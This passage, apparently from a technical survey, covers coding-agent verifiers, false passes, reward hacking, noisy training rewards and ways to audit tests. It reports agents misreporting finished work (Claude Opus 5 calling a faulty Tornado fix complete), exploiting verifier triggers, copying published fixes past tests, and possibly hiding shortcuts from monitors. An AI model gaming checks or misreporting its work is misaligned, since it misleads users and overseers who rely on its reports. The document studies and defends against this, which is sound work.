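An agent can also mislead its user without changing the check. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation. An honest mistake can also misrepresent the situation, and telling the two apart depends largely on what the agent knew. The benchmark therefore gives the agent the relevant facts before it evaluates the agent's report.

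In one published example, a function in Tornado, a Python web framework, had two branches swapped, so it dropped the value of any parameter that had one. The three visible tests still passed because none used a parameter with a value. Claude Opus 5 identified the fault and the correct repair but didn't edit the file. It then noted that the implementation was incomplete and that the tests didn't cover the faulty case. In its final report, it wrote "All tests passing" and described the task as complete and ready for release.

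The statement about the tests was true, but the agent used this real success signal to support a claim that it had just contradicted in its own notes. It was also under pressure because, under its instructions, only a "Completed" status would count towards a tally. In a matching version without this pressure, the code and test results were the same and the agent again left the fault in place, but it reported that the fix was "NOT IMPLEMENTED" and asked for a review. The judge classed that version as an ordinary error.

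The published trace is partly a summary, since its "execution logs" include comments on the model's behaviour that no command would print. But the pattern wasn't unique to this example. Across nine models, the average deception rate in coding tasks rose from about 10% in the neutral versions to 37% in the versions with an added inducement. For Opus 5 it rose from 20% to 64%. Another Claude model judged the cases and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100 from the whole benchmark. Because the inducements were deliberate, the higher rates measure how easily they lead a model to deceive, not how often it deceives users in ordinary work.

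### Is "reward hacking" the right name?

Researchers disagree about what to call these behaviours. A version of *ImpossibleBench* submitted anonymously to a conference calls exploiting tests reward hacking, which it describes as maximising a proxy reward through unintended behaviour. The proxy is passing the tests, and the intended goal is solving the problem. Another version drops the term from its introduction and refers only to "shortcuts" and cheating.

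Ma and colleagues do not consider their own results reward hacking. They argue that reward hacking usually exploits a faulty or leaky proxy, while their tests were sound and a correct library would pass all of them. They also deny that the agents were cheating, and prefer the term "building to the test". But reward hacking as the anonymous paper describes it does not require a faulty proxy. An agent that reaches 222 passes by writing everything into the demo has arguably maximised a proxy in an unintended way. Ma and colleagues come close to this view when they consider whether the agent was "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy".

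Wang and colleagues call the gap between high visible scores and low hidden scores in AgentSWE overfitting, a term that doesn't imply a motive. That seems a better default when those scores are the only evidence. The insecure patches can simply be called incomplete, because they pass the test but miss a requirement.

Reward hacking is also a separate question from deception, since it concerns how the agent treated the check rather than how honestly it reported the result. Sonnet 5.5's special cases fit either meaning of reward hacking, but the model admitted them when asked. Opus 5's report on Tornado was misleading, although the agent had done nothing to make the tests pass.

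The word "reward" also suggests a cause. A deployed agent normally receives no reward for passing a user's tests, so the term makes most sense if the habit comes from training that rewarded passes, including false ones. The Decoder reports some support for this: the UK's AI Security Institute concluded from cybersecurity evaluations that cheating is "substantially shaped" by training techniques and not only by a model's capability. But the log of a single run can't show whether training caused the agent's behavior.

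## What do false passes do to repeated attempts and to training?

Developers often let an agent retry a task until its code passes the tests, and AI companies train models on attempts that passed. Both practices keep the attempts that pass the verifier, so false passes can build up.

### The chance that accepted work is correct

The chance that accepted work is correct is one minus the share of passes that are false, for which the first section gave a formula:

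P(correct given pass) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is the solve rate (the chance that a single attempt is correct), *t* is the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong work that it accepts.

Suppose an agent tries 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones once each, with a verifier that accepts 95% of correct work and 10% of wrong work:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
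|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 60% | 2% |
| Correct and accepted | 57 | 1.9 |
| Wrong and accepted | 4 | 9.8 |
| Chance that an accepted result is correct | 93% | 16% |

Overall, 81% of the accepted results are correct. Now let the agent retry every rejected task. The last row stays the same, because each new attempt at a hard task has the same odds as the one before. But more and more of the accepted results come from hard tasks:

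| Attempts allowed per task | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 59 | 14 | 81% |
| 2 | 107 | 83 | 24 | 78% |
| 5 | 145 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 10 | 171 | 105 | 66 | 61% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Retrying produces more correct solutions, but it adds wrong ones faster. Going from ten to unlimited attempts adds 5 correct results and 24 wrong ones. With unlimited attempts, the verifier marks every hard task as solved, mostly through false passes.

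### When the same wrong answer always passes

The example assumes that attempts at a task are independent, that each is equally likely to be correct, and that each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing.

Most test suites give the same code the same verdict every time, so rerunning them doesn't catch false passes. If a verifier's errors were random on each run, requiring two passes would cut *f*, the rate at which incorrect code passes, from 10% to 1%, and lower *t*, the rate at which correct code passes, only from 95% to 90%.

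The opposite extreme is a set of tests in which one in ten accepts every wrong answer and the rest accept none. The average *f* is still 10%, and 81% of accepted results are still correct after one attempt per task. If the agent retries until every task passes, that share rises to 93%. On the 180 tasks with good tests, only correct work can pass, although a hard task takes about 53 attempts on average. On the 20 tasks with defective tests, nearly any first attempt passes, so the agent rarely retries. All 14 wrong results come from these 20 tasks, and allowing more attempts wouldn't remove them.

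Real test suites probably fall between these extremes, with each test accepting some wrong answers and rejecting others. An agent that changes its code after each failure may eventually reach a wrong answer that passes. The outcome is worse when a test rejects every correct solution, as some of the narrow tests in OpenAI's audits nearly did, because the agent can then only get a false pass or give up.

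### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

The argument about retries comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Earlier work had raised hopes that a weak model could match a strong one if it generated enough solutions and kept one that passed.

The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, along with extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, that add many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests showed whether a passing program was correct. Most models produced at least 200 solutions per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

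In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model called CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates, and the relationship was nearly linear on both benchmarks. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its passing solutions that are correct. For several weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

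Stroebl and colleagues also fitted a model with easy and hard tasks, like the example above, to their data. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the tasks were easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest had a rate of 13%. The tests accepted all correct work and 25% of wrong work. With these values in the formula, 84% of accepted results would be correct after one attempt per task and 72% after unlimited retries. The drop is smaller than in the invented example because the hard tasks are less hard.

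A wrong program that looks finished can also be worse than no program. To account for this, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct result a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. In the invented example, with a penalty of 1, the best limit is three attempts. With repeated attempts, false-pass rates rose more slowly for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers could not explain why.

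More attempts can't overcome false passes in this setup, where the model starts afresh each time and the verifier stays the same. But a coding agent usually reads the failure message and revises its code, which may raise its solve rate on the next attempt, and the experiments did not test this. They also used models from 2024 or earlier, so the measured rates are out of date, though the ceiling still applies to any model with false passes.

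Some verifiers give a score, and the user can raise the score needed to pass. This lowers *f* but also lowers *t*, so the model needs more attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes work by Dorner and colleagues on this trade-off, and adds that the result also depends on how well the model's own attempts cover the correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a theoretical result that the limit depends on how many correct solutions the verifier still accepts when it accepts almost no wrong ones. Measurements with only a few attempts can't predict that limit.

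*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varies the verifier's strength on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The filters range from none, through artificial ones that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, to the benchmark's full set of tests. The full set also decides which programs count as correct, so a false pass by those tests would not show up. Stroebl and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate tests for the final judgement.

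### How test results train a model

A false pass during retries spoils one result, but a false pass during training can change how the model behaves on later tasks.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. GRPO, a common method, turns each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

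Here are the scores for four attempts, of which only A is correct:

| What the verifier accepts | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| A and B | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | −0.6 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In the second row, a false pass rewards B as strongly as A, so A gets less credit than it should. In the third row, a false fail leaves the model with nothing to learn from the group. In the last row, both errors occur, and training pushes the model away from the correct solution.

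Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when such errors are random. Let *w* be the share of attempts that are wrong, *η* a constant that sets the speed of learning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model,

rate of change of *w* = −*η* × (*t* − *f*)/σ × *w*²(1 − *w*)².

Everything in the formula except *t* − *f* is positive, so the sign of this difference determines whether the share of wrong attempts rises or falls. If the verifier accepts correct work more often than wrong work, the share falls. If it accepts both equally often, the model learns nothing on average, and if it accepts wrong work more often, the model gets worse. The formula also gives zero when every attempt is wrong, because the model has no correct attempt to reinforce.

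Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. Each result below is an average over five runs.

| *t* − *f* | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
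| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes at the point the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that noise slows learning without changing the final result, but the experiment doesn't settle this, because training stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind.

In the two rows with a difference of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false fails. The formula can explain this. At the start of training, about 87% of attempts are wrong, so accepting 70% of wrong work makes the rewards vary much more than rejecting 70% of correct work does. The larger σ makes learning less than half as fast. Rad and colleagues point instead to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts the opposite order.

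### When errors average out

If the verifier's errors are random, the same kind of wrong solution passes on some attempts and fails on others. Over many attempts, correct solutions still earn more reward, as long as *t* is larger than *f*. Several studies have found that training can tolerate a surprising amount of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

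Other experiments introduce a different kind of error by changing the reference answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of the answers wrong. With 90% wrong, the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. The researchers made the wrong answers by randomly altering the numbers. A model will rarely give the same wrong number, so these labels probably caused many false fails and few false passes.

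A wrong reference answer that matches the model's own mistake is more dangerous, because the model then earns a reward for the same mistake each time. This is closest to a defective test that accepts a common misreading of the task. The evidence on how much harm it does is mixed:

- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong one. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in maths and science but did worse at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama. Llama's training rewards in maths were nearly the same at every level of noise, which suggests that it was learning the wrong answers.
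- *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that five newer training algorithms did no better than GRPO on noisy data. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths contest, the models trained on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the one trained on clean data kept improving.

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to differences in the kind of noise, since random reversals do less harm than labels that follow the model's own errors. This doesn't explain why Qwen tolerated so many of its own wrong answers in two subjects. Some experiments may also have contained less noise than intended. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of the labels meant to be wrong were actually right.

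Random errors can also leave the model less accurate than it would have been with a correct verifier if training time is limited, or if the training method penalises the model for moving far from its starting version.

### When a model learns the error

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on something in the answer. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built faults into the verifier.

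Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. A verifier that rejected correct answers written in a certain format had much the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format.

Systematic false passes did lasting damage to training. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, nearly every attempt passed, so rewards within each group of attempts were almost identical and learning stalled.

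In two other experiments, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start and still mostly reasoned correctly, so their accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", they began to write code and invent its output. For the sum above, one answer was −33.054 instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

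The false-pass rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A rare false pass can become more frequent if the model sometimes triggers it by chance and earns more reward when it does. In another of these experiments, the trigger word worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to use it. So an audit that finds few false passes before training gives limited reassurance about the model's later behavior.

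Using a trusted verifier every ten steps let the models recover from a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the models kept producing the trigger.

These tasks were artificial, and weak unit tests don't always have this effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model with the original MBPP tests, which accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that stronger tests rejected. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on new problems, and false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. The wrong programs may have had too little in common for the model to learn a shortcut from them.

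Most of this evidence comes from maths problems, and 44 of the survey's 46 training studies use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi also write that no training studies of verification for agents exist yet. That seems too strong, because the company behind Qwen had published one a few months earlier.

### Training coding agents with several kinds of reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that a useful training signal must be scalable (cheap enough to produce in large amounts), faithful (reflecting what the user wants) and robust (staying accurate as the model gets better at earning rewards). Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only part of what users want. Model judges are scalable and can be faithful, but a stronger model may learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at this scale.

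The team tried four sources of reward:

| Task | Source of reward | Difficulty | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing repository issues | Tests, with a monitor that checks the agent's actions | Agents looked up the published fix | Solved without flagged actions: 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Building web pages | A judge model that sees the page in use in a browser | Judges that saw only code and screenshots rewarded longer code | Human-evaluation score: 78 to 84 |
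| Everyday programming | Users' replies, labelled by a model | Only 3.5% of the labelled replies were positive | SWE-bench Verified: 54.2% to 59.8% |
| Writing whole projects | An agent that inspects and tests the code | The evaluating agent often read the code without running it | Benchmark score: 21.6 to 23.5 |

Before training on repository issues, the team removed tasks whose descriptions were unclear or didn't match their tests. These faults were much more common in tasks that the model never solved. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two SWE-bench variants, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

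Better tests could not catch an agent that copied the correct fix from the internet. In an analysis of training runs, only 4.3% retrieved a published solution, but 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all runs. Like the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments, this was a rare action that raised the chance of a reward. The monitor checked the agent's log for such actions and reduced the reward when it found one. The team regularly reviewed new runs and added any other shortcuts they found to the monitor's checks.

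Training with the monitor cut the share of tasks that the agent passed with a flagged action from 28.6% to 0.6%, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The total pass rate, found by adding flagged and unflagged passes, also fell, from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

The monitor also defined which passes counted as clean, so the figures would miss any shortcut the model had learned to hide from it. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that verifiers must develop along with the model. The experiment is evidence that a fixed test suite isn't enough. But it compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed.

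User feedback avoids the limits of a test suite but can also contain false passes. The labelling system infers approval when a user accepts a result and moves on to a new request, but a user who hasn't noticed a bug would do the same.

For whole projects, *The Verification Horizon* reports that a model trained on 9,139 examples approved by the evaluating agent scored 23.5, while one trained on 9,139 randomly selected examples scored 21.6. A model trained on all 19,050 examples, without the agent's filter, scored 24.8 after more training steps. In this case, doubling the data made up for the weaker selection.

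## How can a verifier be tested and repaired before agents rely on it?

A developer can test a verifier much like any other program. The developer first checks how the result reaches the agent, because better tests don't help if their exit code gets lost. The developer then runs the verifier on attempts already known to be right or wrong, strengthens its tests, and examines finished runs for remaining defects in the verifier.

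### Getting the result back intact

The exit code of the test program has to reach the agent, which pipefail and the other precautions described earlier help to ensure. The verifier should also count the tests. This invented script turns a pytest run into one of three verdicts, for a project that had 12 working tests before the agent started:

```
if code == 0 and tests_run >= 12:
    verdict = "pass"
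elif code in (0, 1, 5):
    verdict = "fail"
else:
    verdict = "unknown"
```

Pytest returns 1 when a test fails and 5 when it finds no tests. The script treats both as failures, along with any run of fewer than 12 tests. It reports "unknown" for other codes, such as the one for an internal error. The count should leave out skipped tests, because pytest returns 0 even if it skips all of them. The minimum also catches an agent that deletes tests, but it must be lowered if the task is to remove a feature, or the script will reject correct work.

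No published study seems to have measured how many false passes a minimum test count prevents, but the check takes only a few lines of code, so it is worth adding.

Deciding when a verifier should return "unknown" is harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow it only if someone started the verifier incorrectly or if one of the verifier's own files is missing or unreadable. If the agent was supposed to write a file and left it empty or garbled, the verifier should return "fail". So the same parsing error can lead to "unknown" or "fail", depending on whether the file belongs to the verifier or the agent.

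They adopted this rule after 24 of their checks had reported that they couldn't run when the agent's file was empty or malformed. As a result, agents that might have repaired the file were not able to try. The mistake also excluded 84 of 233 altered files, the hardest cases, from a measurement of the checks, which made the false-pass rate look perfect.

Under this rule, the Django edits that crashed the test runner would have counted as failures, whereas Gao recorded them as "unknown". Both labels keep a crash from counting as a pass, but "fail" is more useful to an agent that can repair its edit, and "unknown" to a researcher who wants to know how the requested tests would have turned out.

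Jarmak also ties each verdict to the versions of the code, the verifier and the environment that produced it, so nobody mistakes a pass on old code for a pass on the current code.

### Confirming the effect

Even an intact exit code shows only how the command ended, so the verifier should also check the result of the task. If the task was to create a file, the verifier should look for the file where the user needs it. If the task was to deploy a service, the verifier should send it a request and check which version answers.

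The evidence for this step comes from individual cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the same tasks with four agent programs, and one failed every task. They investigated and found that their configuration had given it no permission to write files. It also used its own scratch folder instead of the project folder, and in a direct trial it reported "Created and verified" for a file it had put in the scratch folder. The verifier had looked in the project folder and correctly rejected every attempt. Without the investigation, the researchers would have published a false finding about someone else's product, because their own configuration had caused the failures.

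### Trying attempts with known answers

Next, the developer runs the verifier on attempts whose correct verdicts they already know. In this example, the task is to fill in an empty leap-year function. The table shows the results with the two-year test from the first section, then with 1900 added, and then with 2000 also added.

| Attempt | Correct verdict | 2023 and 2024 | With 1900 | With 1900 and 2000 |
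|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No-op attempt (function left empty) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Partial solution (checks only division by 4) | Fail | False pass | Fail | Fail |
| Damaged solution (400 changed to 300) | Fail | False pass | False pass | Fail |
| Different correct solution (calls `calendar.isleap`) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The different correct solution finds nothing wrong here, but it would expose a test that searched the code for the number 400.

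Zhang and colleagues show why testing a grader with only a no-op attempt isn't enough. They confirmed defects in 57 τ²-bench tasks. In 24 of these, all airline tasks, the correct response leaves the database unchanged, so a no-op attempt passes the database comparison. It gets full marks on 23 of them because the grader checks nothing else. On the remaining 33 defective tasks, the grader rejected the no-op attempt but accepted at least one near-miss, so a developer who tried only the no-op attempt would have missed more than half of the defective tasks.

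Someone has to read each damaged solution that passes, because the damage may be harmless. On TB-Science, the official tests accepted 46 of 146 damaged results, but 18 of those had the same effect as the reference solution.

The known attempts should also reach the verifier in the same way as real ones. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that ran the reference solution in the agent's own environment to get the expected result, then failed to undo the changes. If the harness scored an attempt after the session had ended, the grader checked what the reference solution had left behind instead of the agent's work. A no-op attempt scored at that point would probably have passed and revealed the fault, but one scored earlier might not have.

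Agents' solutions can help find false fails. In ReviveBench, Liu and colleagues noticed that three models had produced identical logs that were one step earlier than the stored answer. They then found that the stored answer contradicted a worked example in the task's specification. Agreement between models only justifies checking the stored answer, since the models can share a misreading. Liu and colleagues also solved each case by the method the specification prescribed and recorded the resulting error, which shows whether the grader requires more accuracy than that method can deliver.

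### What 30 rejections prove

Suppose a verifier rejects all 30 wrong attempts that a developer tries. If its true false-pass rate were *f*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *f*)³⁰. At a rate of 10%, that chance is about 4%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is just under 10%. When every wrong attempt is rejected, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts.

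The calculation treats the 30 attempts as a random sample of the wrong work the verifier will meet. In practice, the bound applies only to the kinds of wrong answers tried, and testing 30 versions of one mistake provides little more evidence than testing one.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how misleading such a bound can be. Their repaired checks rejected all 171 files that three mechanical edits had ruined, giving an upper bound of 2.2% by a slightly more cautious formula. The checks also rejected all 38 wrong files that AI agents had written, for a bound of 9.2%. But each mechanical edit destroyed a whole file. When the researchers ran the same repaired checks on the hollowed-out files described earlier, 14 of 60 passed (23%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 35%).

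The supposedly known answers can also be wrong. The first count of false passes in that experiment was 21 of 67, but in seven cases the altered file still met the requirement. For example, one task required tests with no fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had removed the waits.

### Planting small bugs

Damaging the leap-year function is an example of mutation testing, in which a tool makes many small changes to correct code and runs the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. If any test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives, which means either the tests have a gap or the change didn't affect what the program does.

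Most common languages have mutation tools, such as mutmut for Python and Stryker for JavaScript. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, saves time by mutating only the files the agent changed and, if the tests are slow, running them on only a sample of the mutants. The auditor then examines the code where mutants survived.

Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence on what mutation adds. They strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests in stages and counted the tasks where the new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch.

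| Tests added | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average drop in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| New tests written by a model | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for relevant lines that no test had run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests aimed at surviving mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Running more lines of code made little difference, because a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. The mutants helped more, but most of the effect came from writing more tests. The process cost about $5 for each task it strengthened, and it requires a reference solution, which a developer usually doesn't have for new work.

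Mutation can also test verifiers that check something other than code. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers computer tasks that span several applications. Many of its original verifiers checked only whether results were consistent with one another, and 76 of 135 final verifiers used only values computed during the run. The researchers tied these verifiers to stored correct answers and then altered intermediate values in 17,857 runs. The verifiers caught 31% of the alterations, and a comparison with the reference outcome caught another 36%. Neither method caught the remaining 33%, though some of those alterations may have been harmless.

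A developer can also test whether the known attempts are varied enough by deliberately breaking the verifier. *VerifierBench* (2026) removes a required check, or makes it accept everything, and runs the same attempts again. If no verdict changes, none of the verdicts depended on that check. At least one verdict changed for each of the 1,410 modifications across 222 tasks, but the benchmark had already excluded 45 other tasks, so the perfect score partly reflects selection.

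Bhardwaj and colleagues did something similar with three safeguards in their own scheduling code and found that only one had a test. When they deleted another safeguard, the program ran forever instead of failing. Trials like these need a time limit, and timeouts need to be recorded separately from passes.

### Testing the new tests

New tests can also be wrong, so Li and colleagues add a test only if it accepts the reference solution and rejects at least one faulty version that the old tests accepted. The test must also not depend on how the developers wrote their fix. Li and colleagues check this partly by rewriting the fix without changing its behaviour.

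These conditions exclude a lot. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) ran 111 model-written tests on the reference solutions. Of the 105 that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. The audit also examined 92 cases in which a new test had supposedly blocked a known bad patch. It could settle 61 of them by running the code:

- 31 tests accepted the reference solution and rejected the bad patch.
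- 14 rejected the reference solution.
- 16 accepted both.

The audit's own script installed each bad patch with a command ending in `|| true`, which made the script continue even if the command failed. If only part of a patch applied, the script dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. None of the 25 confirmed bad patches applied cleanly, so a test could appear to reject a patch that the script had never fully installed.

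### Properties and reference programs

Property-based testing checks a general rule on many generated inputs. It requires a way to generate valid inputs and a way to decide whether the rule held. One rule for leap years is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97. A function that checks only for divisibility by 4 always gives 100, so it fails on the first input. The damaged function with 300 in place of 400 gives 97 for about two-thirds of starting years and 98 for the rest. Testing one random starting year would probably miss the fault, but testing ten would catch it about 98% of the time.

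In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two model-based tools to write property-based tests for ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated existing ones. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23. So property-based tests find real bugs in established software, but the study doesn't show how many wrong agent patches they would reject.

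If a trusted reference program exists, comparing outputs is simpler. Running the agent's function and `calendar.isleap` on every year from 1 to 3000 would expose both the partial and the damaged solution. But the comparison inherits any error in the reference, and it can reject reasonable behaviour that the specification leaves open. Liu and colleagues recommend working out some expected answers by hand as well, instead of copying them from the program under test.

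### Holding tests back

A developer can also keep the expected answers out of the agent's reach. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) presents SplitBench, which divides each test into two parts. One part runs the agent's program and records the output, and the other compares that output with an answer stored outside the agent's environment. For example, one test passes the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` to an interpreter, which should output "ace". The agent's environment receives the expression but not the answer. If a test uses random inputs, SplitBench generates them from a secret seed, so an agent that has read the checking code still can't predict them.

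SplitBench tests each converted task against known tricks before accepting it. One trick, printing a pass for every expected test without doing any work, fools the original grader but not the split version. The drawback of the split version is that someone has to write the comparison part for each task.

Hiding tests also gives the agent less to learn from, which may be why it lowered scores on ordinary tasks in ImpossibleBench. A compromise is to let the agent run the project's own tests and keep a second, hidden set for acceptance that returns only a pass or fail. Even a pass or fail result helped agents in BOBA-Bench. Submissions need a limit, though, because retries also produce false passes.

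### The cost of stricter checks

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring work to pass a second check as well as the first can't raise the false-pass rate or lower the false-fail rate. Any wrong attempt that passes both checks must have passed the first, and any correct attempt that the first check rejects still fails. If two checks each reject 5% of correct work, together they reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

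New tests can make a verifier reject many more correct solutions. Yu and colleagues had to correct over-strict new tests on 53 of 500 tasks. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired checks rejected none of 62 correct files in one experiment and none of 35 in another. The upper bounds on those rejection rates are 5.8% and 9.9%, so the checks could still reject a noticeable share of correct files. A developer who adds tests should measure how often the verifier accepts wrong attempts and how often it rejects correct ones, which requires examples of both.

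### Scanning transcripts for flaws

Some defects appear only when agents start using a verifier. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners, which are language models instructed to find a particular flaw in the record of a run. They tested four scanners with two models each and compared the results with human judgements.

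| Flaw | Flawed runs caught (GPT-5.4 / Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Sound runs wrongly flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could reach the answer | 70% / 42% | 16% / 5% | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| The answer format was unclear | 25% / 45% | 3% / 11% | 0.30 / 0.37 |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% / 44% | 14% / 6% | 0.74 / 0.54 |
| A tool or the environment was broken | 74% / 17% | 11% / 8% | 0.27 / 0.14 |

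The F1 score combines the share of flaws caught with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect scanner would score 1. GPT-5.4's figures imply that only about one in six of its flags for broken tools was right, because real cases were rare. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have increased their agreement with the scanners.

Reviewers still found real defects in five benchmarks with the scanners' help. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, one task was to run three scripts and report the label of a line in the final plot. The agent read the label in the plotting script without running the full analysis. Other tasks in the benchmark rejected "light blue" when the stored answer was "blue".

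A scan that finds no flaws is weak evidence unless it covers many runs. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if a scanner catches half of all flaws, it must find none in about 120 runs before a developer can conclude that fewer than 5% of runs are affected. A human who catches 80% of flaws would need to find none in about 75 runs. These scanners also can't detect faults that leave no trace in the transcript, such as an error in the scoring code.

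### BenchShield

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults using records from the system that runs the benchmark. Before a run, it examines the task files for ways an agent could see hidden answers, alter the check or supply its own score. During the run, it records what the agent submits and where the score comes from. Crashes, timeouts and skipped checks must never count as passes. It then reports that it found no problem, that the task has a weakness the agent didn't use, that the agent tried or used a forbidden route, or that the evidence is insufficient.

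| Kind of run | Runs | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, no weakness in use | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run on a task with a weakness | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Deliberate exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 96% of the 126 runs where it reached a verdict, or 84% of all 144. A model given the transcript, the task and the score, but not the system's records, was right in 36%. The test was fairly favourable to BenchShield, because 34 of the runs executed the reference solution and the exploits were replays of runs people had already labelled. A full analysis costs $5 to $10 per run. The part that needs no language model takes under two minutes, but developers first have to convert their tasks to a particular evaluation framework.

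Zheng and colleagues also compared six ways of isolating an agent from its grader. Running the verifier in a separate environment helped most, removing 82% to 95% of the exposure to four kinds of tampering or leakage. None of the six helped if the verifier counted a crash as a pass or tested too little, so isolation can't replace the earlier repairs.

### Reviewing tool replies for silent errors

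A developer can also add a check on individual tool replies while the agent works. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a component from IBM Research called Silent Error Review. It is meant for cases such as a web service returning the success code 200 with the text "Service under maintenance". A language model reads the user's request and the reply, then labels the request as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished. The harness can pass this label to the agent.

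On database questions from the LiveAPIBench benchmark, the review nearly doubled one measure of success, the average across groups of questions, and agents needed fewer steps. Wright and colleagues don't report how often it rejects a good reply. This matters because "No results found", one of their examples of a silent error, is sometimes the correct answer. They also didn't test the component on coding tasks. It would probably help with a test log that mentions an error above a final success line, but if the whole log is a normal-looking "12 passed" from an old copy of the code, the reviewing model has no more evidence of a problem than the agent does.

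## Can models write the verifier, or stand in for it?

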